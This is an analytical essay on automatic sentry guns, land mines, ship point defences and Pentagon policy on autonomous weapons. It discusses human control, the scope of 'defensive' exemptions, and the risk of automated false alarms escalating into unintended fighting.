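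The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to buy such guns. A main reason to buy them is to need fewer soldiers at the border, so an army that does will probably move soldiers elsewhere, as Israel did. The buyer therefore has to judge the guns together with the smaller garrison. If the guns stop nine intrusions out of ten but the army halves the number of troops who could deal with the tenth, the border may be safer on most days but much less safe when an intrusion gets past the guns.

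Automatic fire would not have helped a gun that the attackers had disabled. It might have helped an intact gun that had lost contact with its operator, and an army could reasonably want that. But such a gun would be selecting human targets when nobody could signal to it that the army's own soldiers or fleeing civilians were in front of it.

### Land mines and Spider

The land mine is the oldest common weapon that a target sets off by moving. *Robotic Guns* (Schneier, 2007) called Israel's See-Shoot "philosophically no different than land mines". The comparison doesn't fit the system in the passage Schneier quoted, because an operator pushes a button to fire it. It would fit the closed-loop version much better.

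The US Army's Spider does the same job with a person in the loop. Spider is a set of small munitions the Army adopted to replace older anti-personnel mines. When somebody touches a tripwire, the system alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. Early plans also included an option that would have let the intruder set off the munitions directly. Campaigners against mines objected, and the Army later dropped it.

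| Weapon | What happens when someone enters the area | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | It explodes if they step on it or touch its wire | By finding and removing it |
| Spider | It alerts an operator, who may fire | By not firing |
| See-Shoot, as reported in 2007 | Sensors alert an operator, who may fire once an officer approves | By not firing |
| Super aEgis II, automatic mode | It can warn them and then shoot | By switching it off, if anyone is watching |

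An automatic sentry gun has an off switch, can give a warning, and doesn't stay in the ground to injure a farmer 20 years later, as a mine can. But the gun is more dangerous in other ways. A mine usually harms people within a few metres, while a gun with a range of 800 metres and a half-circle of view covers a square kilometre and can keep shooting at everyone in that area.

Most countries have decided that letting people's movement set off mines was a mistake, although armies have long done this and supporters of sentry guns could cite it as a precedent. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers those that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, but not munitions that an operator fires, so it permits weapons like Spider. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make much the same distinction for guns.

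The mine ban treaty also shows how such a limit can weaken. The United States, Israel and South Korea never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian invasion. All five wanted mines to defend their own territory, the same purpose that supporters give for sentry guns.

### Defending forces on the attack

A defensive weapon can also protect people who are attacking. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets in 2024, it was guarding a carrier whose aircraft had just bombed Yemen. Active protection systems make it safer to send tanks into a hostile town. In these cases "defensive" describes the individual shot, not whether the force as a whole is defending or attacking.

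The exemption for defensive weapons in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 now covers weapons that defend unmanned craft, so the meaning of "defensive" matters more. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the new text. He said that if a drone is operating in enemy territory, almost any weapon on it could count as defending it. He imagined a robot dog carrying supplies and armed with an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without the senior approvals that an openly offensive robot would need.

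Kallenborn's example is hypothetical, and the directive's other conditions would limit it by requiring an operator to supervise the robot and a legal review. But the example shows a real gap, because the directive doesn't define how close or how immediate a threat must be before a craft is defending itself. A ship's gun is limited in practice by its short range and by the rule that a target must be approaching. A robot that moves towards the enemy shortens the distance itself, so it can meet a rule about closing speed even if the other vehicle is parked.

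Breaking Defense also notes that the 2023 exemption allows a supervisor to be away from the weapon. By its reading, the weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. That could save a base if an enemy jammed its communications before a missile attack. But it is hard to reconcile with the requirement for supervision, because the supervisor couldn't see or stop the weapon.

### AI that "initiates actions"

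In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its targeting doctrine, the manual on choosing targets, but did not publish it. According to the Bloomberg story in NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. The Pentagon expects these to develop into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This resembles how people supervise a close-in gun in automatic mode, but it would apply to military operations in general.

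The doctrine gives speed as a reason, as supporters of automatic defence do, and says that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. But a ship's crew has only seconds because a missile is coming, while someone planning an attack on a headquarters or a bridge usually has hours and is short of time mainly because they want to act faster than the enemy. Even when the target will soon move, as a mobile missile launcher might, the planner can often let it go, which is not an option for a crew with a missile about to hit them.

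The phrase appears in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is better evidence of what the Pentagon expects than of what its forces do now. "Initiates actions" is vague. It might mean firing a weapon, but it could mean only pointing a camera or proposing a target. Other, more cautious parts of the doctrine warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight and say that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

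### Could a false alarm start an exchange of fire?

Critics worry that if both sides in a crisis have automatic defences, a single false alarm could set off fighting that nobody chose. Suppose two rival warships are 15 km apart, each with its missiles in automatic mode. One ship's system mistakes a flock of birds between them for a missile and launches an interceptor, which flies towards the other ship. The second ship's system detects a fast object approaching and launches at it. The first ship's system now detects a real missile coming towards it and launches again. All this could happen before either captain has worked out what the first target was.

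Whether the exchange grows depends on the average number of launches that each launch provokes. An average of 0.1 leads to about one return launch for every nine false alarms, while an average of 0.9 leads to about nine for each false alarm. If the average is above one, the exchange can grow until someone stops it or the launchers are empty. A ship that fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, as a crew short of time might, could push the average towards two.

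The usual reply is that a point defence hits only what comes at it. This is a good answer for close-in guns. A Phalanx opens fire at about two nautical miles, so a burst fired at birds will fall into the sea well short of a ship 15 km away and give that ship's defences nothing to shoot at. Velez-Green similarly suggests that governments show their intentions by keeping sentry guns fixed in place and short-ranged, so that they can't strike far into a neighbour's territory.

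The reply is weaker for other defences. The S-400 reportedly reaches 250 km, so an automatic launch near a border could destroy an aircraft over another country. If the aircraft has a crew, the mistake would kill people, and their government may retaliate whether or not a person ordered the shot. Some vehicle protection systems, such as Trophy, also calculate where a rocket came from. If an army linked that calculation to a gun that fired back automatically, the system would fire at the launch point as well as the incoming rocket.

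In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre calls an unintended war of this kind a "flash war" and compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices sharply down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. In a wargame described in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Both examples help to show how such a war might happen, but stock exchanges can cancel trades and the wargame used imaginary weapons.

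The individual steps have happened in real life. The Jarrett's automatic gun hit the Missouri in 1991, though the two ships were on the same side and the Missouri didn't fire back. In 2003 an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery because its radar seemed to be a threat, so a defence can provoke an attack without firing. No public record shows two opposing automatic defences firing at each other. This is only mildly reassuring, because rival forces have rarely faced each other at close range with both sides' defences in automatic mode.

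Velez-Green thinks that automatic sentry guns would make war in Korea less likely, because an attack would have less chance of success. This claim is also untested. North Korea has not invaded since 1953, but it had many other reasons not to, including the American troops in the South. Events at the Gaza border suggest that a determined enemy may look for ways to overcome a fixed defence instead of being deterred by it.

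An exchange of fire in the DMZ in May 2020 shows what automation might change. Shots from North Korea hit a South Korean guard post. The South Koreans tried to reply with a remote-controlled machine gun, but it malfunctioned, and they fired back by other means about half an hour after the first shots. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the shooting stopped there. The UN Command, which oversees the armistice, could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired deliberately or by accident. The malfunction caused part of the delay, so the incident doesn't prove that people are more careful than machines. But an automatic system would have returned fire within seconds, before anyone on either side could ask whether the first shots were a mistake.
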